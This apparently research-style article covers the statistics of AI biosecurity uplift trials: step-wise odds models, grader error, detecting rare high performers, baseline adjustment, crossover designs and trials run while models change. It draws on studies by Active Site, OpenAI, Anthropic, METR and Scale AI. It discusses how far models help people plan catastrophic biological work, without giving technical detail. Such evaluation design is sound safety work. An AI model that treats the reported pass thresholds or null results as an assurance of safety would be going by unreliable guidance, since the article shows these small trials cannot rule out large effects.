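log odds of reaching step k or beyond = aₖ + b × (1 for the AI arm, 0 for the internet-only arm)

Each step has its own aₖ, which reflects how hard it is to get that far. A single b applies to the whole task, which means assuming that AI access multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. For example, if the odds ratio is 1.5 and the internet-only arm's rates at three successive steps are 80%, 50% and 10%, the AI arm's rates must be 86%, 60% and 14%. Under this assumption, data from the many people who stop early help to estimate the effect on the few who finish.

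The posterior probability that AI access helped ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks. With weak priors, these figures correspond roughly to one-sided p-values of 0.19 and 0.04. All four results point toward uplift, but none would pass a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

Readers can partly check the assumption by comparing each task's odds ratio for full success with its odds ratio for the trial's registered milestone, a lower standard meant to capture partial progress.

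| Task | Odds ratio at the milestone | Odds ratio at full success |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| RNA quantification | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The assumption seems to hold for cell culture. For cloning, the odds ratio drops below one at the final step, although so few people got that far that chance could explain the drop. If the drop is real, a single odds ratio for cloning mostly describes the earlier steps and overstates the effect on finishing.

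A step scale only works if people pass its steps in order, so the table leaves out virus production. In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded at that task but only 10 reached its milestone, which measured a different property of the sample rather than an easier version of success.

### Does partial progress count?

These finer measures all face the objection that people don't cause disasters with unfinished projects. Active Site concedes that individual tasks and steps are less direct proxies for end-to-end success. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, which seems plausible for participants who simply ran out of time.

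But some of the steps hardly measure progress. Participants complete one by reporting that they have started, and another by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In cloning, AI users made their first request sooner than internet-only participants but requested the *correct* materials at a similar rate. In a later review, Rodriguez and colleagues found far fewer workable plans among AI users than the original coding had implied, so even the step for correct materials is weak evidence of progress.

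Helping participants get further in a task doesn't necessarily make them more likely to finish it, even though participants who get further are more likely to finish. A chatbot may help weaker participants through the early steps, only for them to get stuck on a later step they could never have managed. The AI arm would then show more progress than the control arm but the same number of successes.

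The best reply is that step data show where people stop. In cloning, 22 AI users and 18 internet-only participants reached the milestone, but only 12 of the AI users and 14 of the internet-only participants finished. If that pattern held up in a larger trial, it would mean that AI users were losing their advantage at the final stage, and a later model that helped people past that stage could turn a lot of partial progress into success. A developer deciding on safeguards for next year's models would benefit from knowing this. Completion is still the better primary outcome for a claim about what people can do with today's model, provided that enough people complete the task.

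### Disagreement between graders

Written plans bring in another source of noise, because two experts can give the same plan different scores. Suppose participants' true scores have a standard deviation of 16 points and a single grader's errors have a standard deviation of 12. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(16² + 12²), or 20. Averaging several graders shrinks only the second part:

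standard deviation of scores = √(σ² + g² / k)

Here σ is the spread in true quality, g is the spread of one grader's errors and k is the number of graders. To detect a 10-point uplift with 80% power in a two-sided test, a trial needs 63 people per arm with one grader, 52 with two and 46 with four. Perfect grading would still require 41. When each participant is a scarce expert working for two days, a second grader is usually worth adding, but a fifth or sixth is not.

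The formula covers only random errors. A grader who is harsh on everyone doesn't bias the comparison if the same person marks both arms blind, but using different grading procedures for each arm can. In the RAND study, discussion among the graders tended to lower scores by more than half a point, over twice the 0.22-point gap between the arms.

Grading errors distort results most when successes are rare. Suppose 5% of internet-only plans and 15% of AI-assisted plans would work, a threefold uplift. If graders wrongly pass 3% of the bad plans and wrongly fail 20% of the good ones, the recorded success rates are about 7% and 15%, and the measured uplift is only about 2.1×. About four in ten of the internet-only arm's recorded successes would be bad plans that graders passed. A second expert could catch many of these errors by rechecking every plan that passes, which would take little time because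 so few pass.

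## Can a small study detect an effect confined to a few high performers?

A single successful attack could be catastrophic, so the danger from an AI system may depend less on how much it helps the average user than on how many people it turns into high performers. High performers are participants whose results reach the level at which misuse would be a practical concern. If the system greatly helps only a few people, a small study will usually miss the effect. Researchers may not recruit any of those people, and even if they do, one or two excellent results barely change an average.

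### How little the average moves

Suppose people with only the internet average 40 points on a hard task, with a standard deviation of 20, and anyone who scores at least 85 is a high performer. A chatbot raises the scores of 2% of its users to 90 points and has no effect on the other 98%. The average rises by 0.02 × (90 − 40), which is one point, or 0.05 standard deviations.

| What researchers compare | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Participants per arm for 80% power |
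|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40 | 41 | About 5,200 |
| Share scoring at least 85 | 1.2% | 3.2% | About 680 |

The last column assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level. The chatbot multiplies the number of high performers by 2.6, but a trial that compares average scores with 25 people per arm has only a 7% chance of a significant result, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The AI arm also has a 60% chance of containing none of the people the chatbot helps.

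A high pass mark reduces the required sample here because the whole effect lies above the mark, although such a mark usually discards information. The study would still need 680 people per arm, almost nine times as many as Active Site recruited for each arm.

### What a study with no successes can rule out

If each participant succeeds with probability q, the chance that all n participants fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate:

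upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 25 participants succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 11%. If the true rate were higher, all 25 would fail less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of participants approximates this limit well for all but the smallest samples.

By the same formula, if 1% of the population has the mix of skills needed to benefit greatly from AI, researchers must recruit 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person.

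| People in the AI arm | Upper limit if nobody succeeds | Chance of including anyone from a 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 25 | 11% | 22% |
| 77 | 4% | 54% |
| 299 | 1% | 95% |

An upper limit of 11% is not very reassuring for a catastrophic risk, since it allows for 11 successes if 100 similar people tried. The limit also applies only to people like the participants, working with the same time and resources.

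In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving ten biologists with PhDs up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic scenario. The company would have treated the model's capability as notable if even one plan was credible and owed a lot to the model, provided the results also stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met the standard. Looking for a single success suits an effect confined to a few people better than comparing averages does, but ten people are too few. If 5% of such biologists could write a credible plan with the model's help, a trial of ten would have a 60% chance of including none of them. In June, Anthropic ran a similar trial of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three, and every plan had critical gaps. With no successes in five attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of similar teams is 45%.

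A single success can be strong evidence if nobody could have succeeded without AI. *The role of randomization inference in unraveling individual treatment effects* (2023) applies this reasoning to early vaccine trials. Healthy people who receive a placebo should have no immune response to the vaccine's specific targets, so any response in a vaccinated person is the vaccine's effect on that person. Researchers can then calculate exact limits on how many participants experienced a large effect.

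If one of 25 AI users in an uplift study succeeded, we could be 95% confident that the system enables more than 0.2% of people to succeed, and separately 95% confident that it enables fewer than 18%. This calculation assumes that nobody would succeed without the AI. That assumption would have failed in Active Site's trial, where five internet-only participants completed the core tasks. It is more plausible for Anthropic's virology protocol, which nobody completed in the April comparison. But the internet-only group had six people, so the upper confidence limit on their success rate is 39%.

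### OpenAI's count of high scores

In its 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI compared average accuracy, which rose by 0.88 points among experts, and also counted high scores. In principle, only a 10 meant that someone had completed a task correctly, but OpenAI also considered scores close to 10 worrying, so it set its threshold for concern at 8. It repeated the analysis with a threshold of 7 in an appendix.

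OpenAI counted how many of the five tasks each participant reached the threshold on, then compared the two arms' totals. Experts with GPT-4 had more high scores at both thresholds, and the differences were "moderately large" but not statistically significant. With only 25 people per arm, the lack of significance is weak evidence against an effect. On four of the five tasks, too few people scored 9 or 10 for an analysis at those levels to be useful.

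Marcus pointed to the formulation task, on which one of 25 experts without GPT-4 and four of 25 with it reached the threshold. Marcus wrote that, on one reading, GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed.

The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is:

p = [C(25,4) × C(25,1) + C(25,5)] / C(50,5) = 369,380 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Barnard's exact test, which OpenAI used for individual tasks, is usually more powerful for small counts and gives a p-value of about 0.12. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the share of high scorers or multiplying it many times over.

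If the true rates were 4% and 16%, Fisher's test with 25 people per arm would detect the difference only about 22% of the time. The normal approximation gives a sample size of about 75 per arm for 80% power in a one-sided test, and Fisher's test would need roughly 90.

Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results. If the five tasks were unrelated and each had five high scorers, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to GPT-4 on one or more of them about 60% of the time. A score of 8 also isn't a success by OpenAI's definition. The result is weak evidence that GPT-4 quadrupled experts' chances, though it is a decent reason to run the larger trial of experts that Marcus wanted.

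Marcus argued more convincingly that the threshold offers little reassurance. A real group could work together for much longer than a five-hour session and learn from its mistakes, so a group that scores below 8 in the trial might still succeed in practice.

### Measuring the top of the distribution

A quantile treatment effect is the difference between the two arms' scores at a chosen rank, such as the cutoff for each arm's top 10%. It can reveal effects that are hard to see in an average. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) cites research on a subsidized job-training programme that raised trainees' earnings only in the upper half of the distribution.

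Small samples contain little information about high ranks. With 25 people per arm and bell-shaped scores, the one-sided minimum detectable effect is 0.70 standard deviations for the average, 0.88 for the median and about 1.2 for the 90th percentile. In the example above, the chatbot moves the 90th percentile by about two points, or 0.1 standard deviations. It moves the 98th percentile by nine points, but a group of 25 has an average of only 0.5 people above that rank.

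A quantile effect also doesn't show which people the AI system helped. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) stresses that a difference between quantiles generally doesn't equal a quantile of individual effects, which the data can't identify. The top scorer in the AI group might have been the top scorer anyway, or might have been mediocre without the chatbot. Interpreting a gap at the top as the gain for naturally talented people requires assuming that AI access leaves everyone's rank unchanged.

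Weaker claims about individual gains do not require that assumption. The method in *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) relies only on random assignment. For the largest individual effect, it gives the same result as a conventional analysis that assumes everyone gains equally. In the invented study of 50 volunteers, the one-sided lower limit on the average gain was about half a point, so the data would show only that at least one person gained more than about half a point.

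Other methods fill in the missing data with a model. A responder model assumes that AI access helps only some people, then estimates what share of people benefit and by how much. But the same average gain of one point could come from 2% of people gaining 50 points or from 10% gaining 10 points. The full set of scores narrows the possibilities, but *Treatment response as a latent variable* (2025) shows that without further assumptions, researchers can still estimate only a range for the effect among responders.

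Tail models use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as floods. They estimate from fairly high performers how quickly higher results become rarer, then extrapolate to levels that few or no participants reached. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) uses this approach where the sample has too few extreme observations for direct estimates. Its method assumes heavy tails, in which the chance of exceeding a level falls roughly as a power of that level.

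A score with a maximum of 10 or 100 can't have such a tail. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) proposes a way to relax the tail assumptions, but any extrapolation still requires exceptional results to be related to good ones. They aren't in the example, because the chatbot creates a cluster at 90 points without adding anyone between 60 and 80. The samples in this literature are also much larger. One simulation in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* used 5,000 observations. Tail models seem nearly useless for a trial with 25 people per arm.

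### Selecting or training skilled participants

Researchers can instead recruit the people most likely to become high performers, which is called enriching the sample. If AI access greatly helps 2% of ordinary volunteers but 20% of a carefully chosen group, the number of participants needed for a 95% chance of including at least one such person falls from 149 to 14.

Enrichment works only if researchers know which skills matter. People who are good at biology may not gain the most from a chatbot. Selection can also cause a ceiling effect, and researchers can't extend the result to the wider population unless they know how common people like the participants are.

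Anthropic selects for both kinds of skill by pairing biologists with specialists in using language models. In a defensive exercise on crop disease in June 2026, it compared three teams that included plant-disease specialists with three that had general microbiologists instead. All six teams used Claude Mythos 5. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic called this its strongest evidence from any single evaluation that the model might replace rare expertise. But with three teams of each kind, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the type of biologist made no difference.

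Because every team used the model, the exercise didn't measure uplift directly. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it. Anthropic reports that in the September exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These judgments are informative, but an internet-only arm with equally skilled people would provide much better evidence.

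Training participants is another way to enrich a sample. Righetti, writing for METR, notes that an uplift trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI systems, although doing so might have helped them troubleshoot. Training would show what more determined users could achieve. The results would apply to would-be attackers only if those attackers would learn the same techniques, which seems a reasonable assumption for simple ones.

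Some medical trials start with a broad group and continue only with the subgroup that seems to benefit. Researchers then have to correct for having picked the group with the best early results. *Confidence intervals for two-stage adaptive designs with subpopulation selection* (2026) tests such corrections in simulated antidepressant trials, including a scenario where the drug helps only severely depressed patients. The corrected intervals contain the true effect about 95% of the time but are wider than ordinary ones, which offsets some of the gain from focusing on the subgroup.

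### Case studies of the best results

Researchers can also study how the best participants succeeded, using the detailed records that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends. A transcript might show that a chatbot supplied an idea the participant had missed for days. That counts as uplift only if the participant wouldn't have found the idea elsewhere, which a case study can make plausible but can't prove.

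The best result also depends on how many people took part. The April virology trial had 12 AI users and six people with only the internet. If scores follow a bell curve and AI makes no difference, the best of the 12 will still score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on average than the best of the six. Comparing best results is fairer when the groups are similar in size. Anthropic reports results for 12 people with Claude Mythos Preview and ten with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The best protocol in each group had two critical failures, but the Mythos Preview users made about two fewer on average, which suggests progress that the best results don't show.

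### Why typical novices may still be the right people to study

If would-be attackers resemble a random sample of novices, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success. That number rises by the same amount whether AI access adds two percentage points to everyone's chance or makes success certain for 2% of people who would otherwise fail. A risk estimate should therefore use the average success rate rather than the average score, which can be misleading, as in the example above.

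When there are few attackers, probably none of them is an exceptional user. With ten attackers drawn at random, there is an 18% chance that at least one belongs to the 2% whom the chatbot helps. With 100 attackers, the chance is 87%. The importance of rare high performers therefore depends on how many attackers there are and how skilled they are. Having few attackers doesn't justify ignoring high performers, because an 18% chance of a catastrophe would still be intolerable.

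Novices also far outnumber experts. If there are 1,000 novices for every expert and both groups are equally likely to attempt an attack, raising novices' success rate by 0.1 percentage points adds ten times as many successes as raising experts' rate by ten percentage points. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, whereas expert judgment often takes years, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If this is right, a lack of laboratory experience is a weaker barrier to misuse than many people assume.

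Average results can also show broad gains quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to more than 17%, often bringing them close to or above expert level. In the post for METR, Righetti considers the novice trial informative about other threats too, because models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

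### Why expert uplift may matter more

Experts start closer to the dangerous level, so the same gain moves more of them past it. Suppose novices average 40 points and experts 65, both with a standard deviation of 20, and a chatbot adds ten points to everyone's score. If the dangerous level is 85, the share of experts above it rises by 15 percentage points and the share of novices by about three. If the level is 95, the shares rise by about nine percentage points and one percentage point. The experts' relative advantage grows with the difficulty of the task, so expert uplift probably matters most for novel weapons. Novices may still account for more of the risk from simpler weapons because there are so many of them.

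Anthropic observed in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so some of the advantage of being skilled at using AI may be shrinking.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether AI helps stronger or weaker workers more. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews studies in which AI helped weaker workers most, including one where inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. In those studies, the AI either supplied expertise the weaker workers lacked or did tasks it could do reliably. When users had to judge open-ended or unreliable advice themselves, AI sometimes widened the gap between stronger and weaker users or made results worse. Planning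 a difficult biological project seems closer to this second situation. But several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than the students but also had a less restricted version of GPT-4, so the trial can't show that expertise made the difference.

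Testing experts could also give an earlier warning. If a model helps skilled people reach a dangerous level before it helps novices do so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will learn of the danger too late. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now, but warns in the post for METR that success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure. Sample size is also a problem, because detecting a rise in the experts' success rate from 4% to 16% would take about 150 of them, three times as many as OpenAI recruited.

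## How far can better design replace more participants?

A study that needs 150 experts but can find only 50 may still be worth running. The precision of a comparison depends on how much people's scores vary as well as on how many people take part, and some of that variation is predictable. Able people tend to do well with or without a chatbot, so a design that accounts for differences in ability can detect smaller effects with the same number of participants.

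In a simple two-arm study with n participants per arm and outcome variance σ² within each arm, the variance of the estimated difference between the arms (its squared standard error) is 2σ²/n. Halving this variance through better design improves precision as much as doubling the number of participants.

### Balancing the arms in advance

In stratified randomization, researchers group participants into strata by something that predicts success, then randomly assign half of each stratum to each arm. This keeps chance from putting most of the able participants in one arm, which is a real risk in very small studies. If four of ten participants have useful experience, simple random assignment to two arms of five puts at least three of the four in the same arm 52% of the time.

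The variance of the gap becomes:

variance = (1 − B) × 2σ²/n

B is the share of the variation in scores that lies between strata. If B is 16%, the study is as precise as one with 19% more participants. The analysis has to include the strata, though. An ordinary t-test calculates its standard error as if participants had been assigned without strata, so it misses most of the gain.

Strata can be as small as two people. Researchers with ten participants could form five pairs of similar people and randomize within each pair. But the test would then use only five differences, which raises its significance threshold from 2.31 to 2.78 standard errors. Pairing would have to remove about 31% of the variance just to offset that increase.

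Active Site stratified its trial only by morning or afternoon session, for logistical reasons. Hong and colleagues later found that nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the internet-only arm, with an odds ratio of 1.95 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.44). The estimate for the AI arm was similar but not quite significant. If the odds ratio describes a difference of one standard deviation in reasoning scores, reasoning explains about 10% of the variation in who succeeded. Making full use of those scores would then have given 153 participants the statistical power of about 170 on that task, which would have helped but not enough to make up for the trial's low power.

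### Adjusting for a baseline score

Strata treat everyone in a group as equally able. Covariate adjustment uses the full baseline score instead. The analyst fits a regression that predicts each person's result from their baseline score and their arm, which in effect compares people in the two arms who started at the same level:

variance = (1 − R²) × 2σ²/n

R² is the share of the variation in results that the baseline score explains. If R² is 25%, adjusting for the baseline score reduces the variance to 75% of its original value, which improves power as much as adding a third more participants (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). With 25 people per arm, the minimum detectable effect falls from 0.79 to 0.69 standard deviations.

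The table compares adjustment with stratification for the same baseline score, assuming bell-shaped scores.

| Use of a baseline score that explains 25% | Variance removed | Equivalent increase in participants |
|---|---|---|
| Two strata, split at the median | 16% | 19% |
| Three equal strata | 20% | 25% |
| Five equal strata | 22% | 29% |
| Full score in a regression | 25% | 33% |

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 96 Google software engineers. After adjusting for factors known to affect how long developers take, the researchers estimated that AI features cut time on a complex task by about 21%, but the confidence interval was still wide.

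Adjusting for baseline variables can reduce precision in very small studies, because the analyst must estimate each variable's effect from the same few people. With n people per arm and k baseline variables, this multiplies the variance of the estimated treatment effect by about 1 + k/(2n − k − 3). One variable that does not predict the outcome raises the variance by 17% with five people per arm but only 2% with 25. Five such variables raise it by 42% with ten people per arm. A small study should therefore adjust for only one or two good predictors, rather than every variable collected at intake.

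Good predictors aren't obvious in advance. In Active Site's trial, neither prior experience with biology nor with language models clearly predicted success at cell culture. Reasoning was one of several candidate predictors, so its result could partly be luck, although the similar estimate in the AI arm makes that less likely.

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested stratifying on prior experience and controlling for people's skill with AI. However, skill with AI may predict results only in the AI arm. If it explains 25% of the variation there and none in the internet-only arm, adjusting for it reduces the variance of the gap between the arms by only about 6%. It may still be worth measuring, because it shows who benefits from the chatbot.

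Researchers also need to measure the baseline before anyone gets the AI system. Active Site gave its baseline surveys at the fifth session, when people in the AI arm could already have changed their views of their own skill with chatbots. Researchers need to name the baseline variables in advance too, because five candidates give 32 possible sets to adjust for, and someone could choose the set that produces the result they want.

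### Why adjustment changes an odds ratio

When the outcome is a score, adjusted and unadjusted analyses estimate the same average effect. With a yes-or-no outcome, the usual adjusted analysis (logistic regression) estimates a different odds ratio from the unadjusted analysis, even if the arms are perfectly balanced.

Suppose half the participants are beginners with a 20% chance of success and half are skilled, with an 80% chance. Suppose also that a chatbot triples everyone's odds of success.

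| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20% | 43% | 3.0 |
| Skilled people | 80% | 92% | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 50% | 68% | 2.1 |

The odds ratio is 3.0 in an analysis that adjusts for skill and 2.1 in one that doesn't. Both are correct, because the first is the change in odds for people of a given skill and the second is the change for the whole group. But a reader who compared an adjusted result for one model with an unadjusted result for another could mistake the effect of adjustment for a difference between the models.

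One solution is to use the regression to predict every participant's chance of success with AI and without it, then average each set of predictions. The difference or ratio between the averages has the same meaning as in an unadjusted analysis and keeps most of the gain in precision. The gap between the adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios also shrinks when success is rare. If the success rates were 2% and 10% instead of 20% and 80%, the unadjusted odds ratio would be 2.8.

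Adjusting for baseline skill hardly helps when success is rare. In that second example, skilled people are five times as likely to succeed as beginners, yet skill explains less than 3% of the variation in results, because most of the skilled people fail too and the baseline score doesn't predict which of them will succeed. For a primary outcome like Active Site's, with nine successes among 153 people, even an excellent baseline test would have added very little power.

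### Several tasks per person

A single task is a noisy measure of what someone can do. If each person completes k tasks, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a person's average score is:

variance = σ² × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] / k

If each participant completes five tasks and their scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of a participant's average score is (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5, or 52% of the variance for one task. Adding more tasks can never reduce it below 40%, because averaging evens out luck on individual tasks but not lasting differences between people.

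| Tasks per person | Variance, compared with one task | Minimum detectable effect, 25 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 43% | 0.52 |
| No limit | 40% | 0.50 |

The last column is in standard deviations of a single task's score. Most of the benefit comes from the first few tasks.

Five tasks per person give the same precision as recruiting 1.9 times as many people for one task each, but they take more than twice as many hours of work in total. The extra hours are worthwhile when finding and vetting people is harder than keeping them for another day, as it often is with experts, but less so for student volunteers paid by the hour.

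### Working with and without AI

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without the AI system. Half of the participants start with it and half start without it. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences in ability, the part of the variance that extra tasks can't reduce. If N people each do one task under each condition, the variance of the estimated effect is:

variance = 2σ² × (1 − ρ) / N

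A two-arm study with N people in total has a variance of 4σ²/N, so the crossover's variance is (1 − ρ)/2 times as large. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, an ideal crossover needs a quarter as many participants, so detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 32 people instead of 126.

Part of that saving comes from asking everyone to do two tasks. If people in the two-arm study also did two tasks each, the crossover would still need only a third as many participants.

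The ideal case assumes that nothing carries over from one condition to the next. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body, but waiting doesn't make people unlearn what a chatbot taught them. Suppose participants who start with AI keep half of their gain when they lose access. The difference between their scores with and without AI is then half of the true effect. For participants who start without AI, the difference is the full effect. Averaging the two groups gives three quarters of the true effect, so a true uplift of 0.5 standard deviations is measured as 0.375.

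In misuse testing, this error makes a model look safer than it is, and adding participants doesn't fix it. Researchers can analyze only the first period, before any carryover is possible, but with 32 people that leaves two arms of 16 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.99.

Order also matters because people improve with practice or get tired. Starting half the group in each condition cancels this out as long as practice and fatigue affect both halves equally. The model's developers may also change it between the two periods.

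### METR's trial of 16 developers

METR took the within-person approach further. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomized whether developers could use AI tools on each task. Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use them.

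A trial with one task each and eight developers per arm could have reliably detected only an effect of about 1.4 standard deviations. Randomizing tasks within people does much better. If each of N people does m tasks, half of them with AI, the variance of the average effect is:

variance = [τ² + 4σ² × (1 − ρ) / m] / N

Suppose 16 people do 15 tasks each, with a correlation of 0.4 between one person's tasks. If AI affects everyone equally, the standard deviation of the true effect across people (τ) is zero, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.28 standard deviations. If τ is 0.5, the minimum detectable effect rises to 0.45. Even an unlimited number of tasks would lower it only to 0.35, so detecting a smaller effect would require more people.

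A study of sixteen people also gives only a rough estimate of τ, the standard deviation of effects across people. Even if researchers could measure each person's effect perfectly, a 95% interval for τ would run from about 26% below the estimate to 55% above it. A group that small will usually miss rare high performers, however many tasks each person does.

Having each participant do some tasks with AI and others without it suits experienced developers because they already know their projects well, so AI help with one task probably teaches them little that they need for the next. A novice learning laboratory work may learn much more from that help and carry it into later tasks done without AI.

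Becker and colleagues also asked the developers to estimate AI's effect on their speed. Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually slowed them down, and they misjudged this even after working many times with and without it. This is a reason to be cautious about the estimates experts gave Anthropic of how long a plan would have taken without its model, although people may be better at judging very large effects.

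### Scale AI and SecureBio's study of 57 novices

Scale AI and SecureBio's February 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks shows what many short questions can achieve. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices and used two designs.

Ten people without science degrees worked through about 200 written and multiple-choice questions from six of the eight task sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI. The published allocation implies nearly 400 answers, or roughly 39 per person. The other 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically worked on one longer coding task each, either with or without AI.

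Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The odds ratio for a correct answer was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which Zhang and colleagues incorrectly describe as novices being 4.16 times more accurate.

The effect is nearly six standard errors from zero on the log scale. By comparison, a two-arm trial in which each person answered one question would need about 103 people per arm for 80% power to detect a rise from 5% to 17%.

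Some people were more able than others, as in Active Site's trial, and some questions were harder than others. A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both:

log odds of a correct answer = average for the task set and condition + person's skill + question's difficulty

The model can also let the effect of AI vary from person to person. Zhang and colleagues describe such a model for features of the written responses, such as whether someone expressed confusion. They are less clear about which model produced the odds ratio of 4.16. If it was a similar model, that ratio applies to a given person on a given question and isn't directly comparable with an unadjusted odds ratio from another trial.

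The main weakness is that six of the eight task sets depend on ten people. Suppose the true effect varies between people by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the published interval doesn't account for this. If the whole estimate came from those ten people, accounting for the variation would widen the interval to about 2.3 to 7.4, which is still far above one. The finding that AI helped therefore looks solid, though the exact size of the effect is less certain.

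The ten participants also alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one, and chose questions from a shared list. They could stop when they felt they had stopped making progress, and most earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. They might therefore have given up sooner when working without AI, which would exaggerate the uplift. Anything they learned while using AI that helped them later without it would have reduced the measured uplift, but probably not by much, because the questions covered many topics and some AI users wrote that they were mostly finding answers, not learning biology.

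The longer tasks gave less consistent results. The AI arm did significantly better on two of the three coding tasks, and nobody scored on the third. On a virology design task lasting up to 13 hours, the internet-only arm averaged 0.58 and the AI arm 0.53, but the difference was not significant. About 15 people attempted that task. With seven in one arm and eight in the other, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. Everyone also received the key scientific paper, which removed one way a chatbot could have helped.

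A modest sample was therefore enough to detect a large effect across many short questions, but not a moderate effect on one long task. Long tasks are closer to what misuse would require but are also the hardest to repeat.

### A practice task before random assignment

If participants learn too much for a crossover to work, researchers can still get some of its benefit by having everyone do a similar task with only the internet *before* random assignment, then adjusting for the score. Nobody has used the AI system at that point, so nothing can carry over from it.

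The table assumes 50 people, six tasks each and a correlation of 0.4 between any two tasks. The two-arm rows have 25 people per arm.

| Use of the six tasks | Variance, compared with one task per person | Equivalent people per arm | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six after assignment | 50% | 50 | 0.56 |
| One before, five after | 36% | 69 | 0.48 |
| Two before, four after | 32% | 78 | 0.45 |
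| Ideal crossover, three with AI and three without | 10% | 250 | 0.25 |

Having participants do one of the tasks before they are assigned to an arm takes no extra time and helps as much as adding 19 people per arm. This practice task helps so much because it measures the lasting differences in ability that remain after averaging the later tasks. The crossover design is far more precise, but its figure applies only if participants retain nothing useful from the chatbot.

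Active Site could have measured baseline skill with little extra work. Everyone had to attempt a pipetting exercise before moving on, and participants already attended four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to an arm. A pipetting test at that stage would have given a baseline score for all 153 people. It might have predicted success at cell culture, which also depends on careful handling, but it would probably have been a weaker predictor for cloning, which is difficult largely because of the planning.

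## Can a trial keep up with new models?

The designs described so far make a trial more precise but not faster. Righetti, writing for METR, counted four frontier models launched during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session, so the laboratory work took up only about a quarter of the time from the first session to publication.

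### What a trial measures when the AI changes midway

Active Site added GPT-5 to the AI arm's models at session 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35, so participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five.

The trial therefore estimates the effect of eight weeks' access to whatever Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered that summer. This effect is well defined because everyone in the AI arm got each new model on the same day. If some participants had received GPT-5 weeks before others, "AI access" would have meant different things for different people. Paskov and colleagues point out that a change that reaches all participants at once can leave the comparison between arms fair, although the result then describes a changing system instead of a fixed one.

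The trial can't measure GPT-5's effect, partly because the model was available for only 12 of the 39 sessions. If using it from the start would have raised the success rate by ten percentage points, and its benefit is proportional to the time available, it would have added about three points in the trial. Comparing AI users' results before and after session 28 wouldn't isolate its effect either, because by then they had weeks of practice, and the people still working on a task were mostly those who had found it hard. The internet-only arm could in principle show how much of the later progress came from practice, but it had only nine completions, which is far too few.

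### The case for frozen model versions

A model can also change while keeping the same name. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had started refusing more requests while the practitioner's team was still designing its experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The practitioner said that researchers running a three-month study could end up "comparing apples and oranges" without knowing it.

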